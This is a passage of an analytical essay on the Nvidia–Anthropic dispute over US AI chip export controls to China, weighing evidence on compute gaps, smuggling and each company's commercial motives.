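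Huang could reply that Beijing turned against American chips because Washington had shown it might cut off the supply at any time. This is plausible, and Vaid (2025), in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*, also describes the controls as pushing China to invest in its own supply chain. But Huawei launched its Ascend chips to compete with Nvidia's in 2019, three years before the AI chip controls. The controls probably sped up a policy China would have followed anyway, though nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them.

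Washington's stated concern was that the banned chips could strengthen China's military and weaken America's lead in AI. Whether the export controls addressed that concern depends on how much computing power Chinese developers had and what they built with it. Nvidia's lost sales are a cost of the controls, not evidence that they failed, because a ban that worked perfectly would reduce its sales of the banned chips in China to zero.

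### Did the controls slow China down?

Anthropic had argued in its April submission that the controls were working, and quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the chip embargo was his main constraint. It also compared Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. The table gives Anthropic's figures for computing speed, in trillions of operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work.

| Chip | Year | Speed | Power (watts) | Speed per watt |
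|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

In the first pair, Huawei's chip was ahead in speed per watt. Over the next few years Nvidia improved by 167% on this measure and Huawei by 14%, which left the 910C at half the GB200's level. These figures count against the idea that Huawei was quickly catching up by 2025. But a company with enough electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei's complete systems nominally matched or exceeded Nvidia's. The figures therefore show that Chinese computing power cost more to run, but not that China couldn't get enough of it.

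Huawei has also increased its output faster than Anthropic's account of its factories would suggest, shipping nearly twice as many AI chips in the first half of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. But the increase of at most 272,000 chips replaced only about half of the 533,000 that Nvidia lost, though smaller Chinese makers covered some of the rest. Chip counts also don't distinguish a weak H20 from a powerful B200, so they don't show how much computing power China gained or lost.

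To assess how the controls affected AI developers, Anthropic relied on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Between 2019 and 2021, Chinese labs' training compute grew fast enough to put them on course to match or pass American labs. After late 2021, American labs increased their training compute about fivefold a year, while Chinese labs increased theirs about threefold.

At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by a factor of 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67, in one year. Over three years, American training compute grows by a factor of 125 and Chinese by a factor of 27, so the ratio grows by a factor of about 4.6.

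Anthropic presented this as a sign that the controls had slowed Chinese labs, but the timing only partly fits. The slowdown began in late 2021, and the first controls on AI chips came in October 2022, so something else must have started it. Controls also take time to have an effect, because labs keep the chips they already own. DeepSeek, for example, had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls covered that chip. Epoch AI described its estimate for at least one Chinese model as speculative.

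A 4.6-fold gap in compute amounts to a fairly short delay. If American labs increase their compute fivefold a year, they passed the current Chinese level only about eleven months ago. Each further year at the same rates adds a little under four months to the delay. Chinese labs that were level with American labs in late 2021 would therefore have been about 19 months behind in training compute by late 2026.

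### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI's comparison stops in early 2025, so it cannot show whether Chinese compute kept growing at the slower rate. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American models on public release, which suggests a gap smaller than 19 months. Either the difference in compute grew more slowly than those rates imply, or Chinese labs got more out of the compute they had, or both.

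Huang's own statements are of little help in judging the gap between China and America in AI, because he offered no measurement and was arguing against new American regulation at the time. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race", and later the same day he said that China was "nanoseconds behind America", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025).

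A gap of months between American and Chinese labs can support either company's argument. Huang can point out that Chinese labs stayed close despite four years of controls. Anthropic can answer that with as many chips as they wanted, those labs would have been even closer, or ahead. The companies also focused on different periods. Anthropic expected powerful AI by 2027, so it would accept a stronger Huawei later if controls delayed China now. Huang was more worried about whose technology the world would build on in the long run.

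Some Chinese labs also made up for the chips they could not buy by using smuggled ones, and others rented chips in data centres abroad. The rented chips never enter China, so they are not counted in its market shares.

Chinese labs can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. The new model gains some of the American model's abilities with much less compute than the American developer used. Smuggling and rental depend on American chips, and this kind of distillation depends on American models. To the extent that Chinese labs kept up in these ways, their progress is evidence of gaps in the controls, but not that Huawei had replaced Nvidia.

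## Was either company arguing for its own advantage?

Both companies stood to gain from the policies they recommended. Nvidia sold the chips that the controls restricted, and Anthropic competed with the Chinese developers who wanted to buy them. Nvidia accused Anthropic of self-interest in May 2025, when its spokesperson spoke of manipulating regulators. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes a blunter Nvidia statement from that summer: "Lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation."

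To economists, regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. In arguments about AI, the term usually means that a company is pressing for rules that will hurt its rivals more than itself, which is what Nvidia accused Anthropic of doing. Under the economists' definition, the charge fits Nvidia at least as well as Anthropic, because BIS regulates Nvidia's exports and dropped the AI Diffusion Rule for reasons similar to Nvidia's.

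### The case against Anthropic

Much of the evidence for Nvidia's charge comes from Anthropic's own publications. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper of 14 May 2026, describes a future the company hopes for, in which a few labs, all American, are one to two years ahead of China, and Chinese AI companies win hardly any customers outside a small group of autocracies. Anthropic wants this outcome for the sake of democracy, but it would also remove Anthropic's cheaper competitors from most of the world market.

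Anthropic also asked for a rule that would bind its American rivals. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, said in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that this put national security ahead of "near-term profit", and urged Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole AI sector. Without such limits, the customers Anthropic had turned away could go to another American developer.

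Export controls could also help Anthropic get the chips it needs. Anthropic (2025) predicted in its 6 March submission to the White House that training a single leading model would require about five gigawatts of electrical power by 2027. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China may go to American buyers instead, or become cheaper for them. This effect was probably small for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, but would be larger for the H200, which American companies also buy.

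Anthropic also depends less on Nvidia than many developers do, because it uses chips made by Amazon and Google. Both companies have invested in Anthropic and might gain from a rule that hurt Nvidia. This is the weakest part of the charge, because Chhabra wanted to keep H200-class chips from China whichever company made them, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power Amazon and Google could install abroad.

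Nvidia's complaint about open source concerned AI regulation more generally. In the March submission, Anthropic had also asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, so if the restrictions covered published models, they would affect Anthropic little but could badly hurt developers who give their weights away. Nvidia has an interest in free models too, since anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it.

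### Anthropic's record

Anthropic replied in May 2025 that national security is bigger than any single company's interest. That does little to settle whether either company was arguing for its own advantage, since Huang eventually said something very similar. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made the remark in December 2026. Better questions are whether Anthropic held its position before the quarrel, and whether it kept to it when doing so went against its own interests.

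Anthropic had supported export controls before the dispute. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's models had alarmed investors, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case for the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could not get those chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He denied that the controls were a way to "duck the competition" and wrote that American companies would still need better models than Chinese ones.

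Amodei also wanted the government to ban the H20, and Anthropic asked for this again in March. The government imposed its licence requirement in April. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic caused the decision, but it had asked for a measure that cost Nvidia billions of dollars. But in the same essay, Amodei called the 17% fall in Nvidia's share price after DeepSeek's release "baffling" and thought the release was not bad for the company.

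In its March submission, Anthropic went beyond security and urged the government to find every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to it. That would create a large market for companies like Anthropic. Anthropic also wrote that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical security risks, developers including itself should have to test for them.

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that China might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle. He probably underestimated the problem. Epoch AI's later central estimate of smuggled computing power is worth about $15.5 billion, at about $23,500 per H100. In January he treated the limited scale of smuggling as a sign that the controls worked, but by April Anthropic was citing smuggling as a reason to tighten them. Those positions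 are compatible, but they suggest that Anthropic would have supported strict controls however much smuggling there was.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the ChinAI newsletter's critique of the 2028 paper, compares Anthropic's views on China to religious dogma, including an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. If that is right, dogma rather than profit could explain Anthropic's position, and the company could sincerely believe its arguments and still be wrong.

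Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is better evidence of its sincerity than any statement, because it gave up revenue. But Chhabra did not say how much revenue, and the policy also made it harder for Chinese labs to copy Claude through distillation. The government has not always favoured Anthropic either. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, it used an export control directive to suspend access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

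### What Nvidia stood to lose

Nvidia's interest is easier to measure, though the figures people cite for it measure different things. *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* (Rogelberg, 2025) gives the cost of the April 2025 licence requirement. Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock it could no longer sell, and recorded $4.5 billion. It also missed $2.5 billion of revenue that quarter because it could not ship H20s. According to EconoTimes, Huang gave investors a far larger figure on 28 May 2025, but that was his estimate of the whole Chinese AI market.

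| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $12 billion | Nvidia's H20 sales to China in 2024 |
| $16 billion | H20 orders from Chinese firms before the licence requirement, as cited by Anthropic |
| $5.5 billion | The H20 charge Nvidia expected in April 2025 |
| $4.5 billion | The H20 charge it recorded |
| $2.5 billion | Revenue it missed in the same quarter |
| $50 billion | Huang's estimate of China's AI market |
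| $0.4 billion | A later charge on H200s, for the six months to 26 July 2026 |

The $16 billion in orders works out at about $12,300 per chip, close to the 2024 price, so Anthropic's figure is at least plausible. The orders were also worth a third more than all the H20s Nvidia sold to Chinese firms in 2024. This gave Nvidia a strong financial reason to want the controls relaxed, although it could survive without the business, since its quarterly revenue still rose 69% from a year earlier.

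It is hard to argue that the export controls both cost Nvidia a lot of sales and gave Anthropic many more chips. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it cannot sell to China. This increases Anthropic's supply, and Nvidia loses mainly the higher prices that extra bidders would bring. When chips are plentiful, Nvidia loses the sales to China outright, but Anthropic gains no supply.

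Huang told CNN in June 2025 that Nvidia would leave China out of its forecasts and treat any reopening of the Chinese market as a bonus. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Rogelberg that Huang was "10% politician, 90% CEO", but agreed with him that the controls could help China catch up.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She said his friends in the Trump administration stood to make money too. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, warned against putting profit before security. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that it would expand its compliance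 programme to cover more than 100,000 chips already in data centres, EconoTimes reported. Given the timing, the expansion may reflect pressure from Congress more than Nvidia's earlier priorities.

### Oracle's position

The cloud company Oracle, like Nvidia, opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, and *America Last* (Glueck, 2025) set out its objections that February. The rule let approved American cloud companies place at most half of their computing power abroad, with at most a quarter in all Tier 2 countries together and 7% in any one of them. A company that reached the 7% limit in three Tier 2 countries would have only 4% left for about 140 others.

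Oracle had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, which would have limited its data centres abroad. But it agreed with Anthropic about China. Glueck wrote that the United States should use every means to keep Chinese developers from getting American chips for new frontier models. He objected that the rule limited sales to countries that posed little threat and, like Huang, expected those countries to turn to Chinese suppliers.

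Glueck also argued that customers of an American cloud company could not divert its chips, because the company kept possession of them. This argument addresses physical smuggling well, but not remote use. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic cited *Financial Times* reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

### Huang and Amodei

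Huang criticised Amodei by name at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 11 June 2025. Asked about Amodei's forecast that AI could automate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang wanted companies to develop it in the open, not "in a dark room".

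Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard for all developers, including Anthropic. Amodei was angrier on the *Big Technology* podcast on 30 July, where he called the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", Lichtenberg reports. In early 2026 he said he was uneasy about how quickly power had concentrated in AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). These statements contradict Huang's account of what Amodei believes, but they don't show how his proposals would affect competition, because a rule can favour a company even if its chief executive dislikes monopoly.

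On 18 November 2025, less than four months after the podcast, Anthropic (2025) announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, which would run Claude on Nvidia hardware. It also planned to use up to one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. Part of the investment could therefore return to Nvidia as chip sales. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider.

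The investment did not visibly change Anthropic's position. Two weeks later, on 2 December, Chhabra asked senators to resist selling H200-class chips to China and said that relaxing the controls could be as great a mistake as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He did not name Nvidia, but he rejected one of the main arguments for selling, that China would come to depend on American technology. He said Beijing would accept that dependence only until it could make everything itself.

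Amodei was less diplomatic after Trump approved H200 sales. "I think this is crazy," he said in Davos on 20 January 2026, comparing the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that he was criticising a major investor in his own company. He said he meant the policy, not particular people, according to IBTimes UK. The comparison is poor because most uses of an H200 are harmless. His more specific argument was that the United States was "many years ahead" in making chips and did not need to give up that lead, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. He also questioned whether chip sales spread American influence, according to Analytics India Magazine.

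Anthropic called for tighter controls again in its May 2026 paper, and Amodei did so in July. Nvidia did not adopt Anthropic's view, and Huang was still defending licensed sales to China in December 2026. He had accepted more limits by then, but the congressional investigation explains that better than Nvidia's investment in Anthropic does. The stake of up to $10 billion was also small compared with the Chinese market, which he had valued at $50 billion.

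### What a motive can show

The charge of capture came up again in late 2026, over different proposals. In November Amodei called for laws that would require outside testing of the most advanced models and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Such laws would bind Anthropic too, but a large company could afford to comply more easily than a small one.

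Nvidia had a commercial reason to play down smuggling, and Anthropic had one to emphasise it. These motives are a reason to check what each company said, but they aren't evidence that either was wrong, because a company can profit from a policy that is also right. Newspaper investigations and customs reports exposed errors on both sides, and the strength of that evidence doesn't depend on what either company stood to gain.
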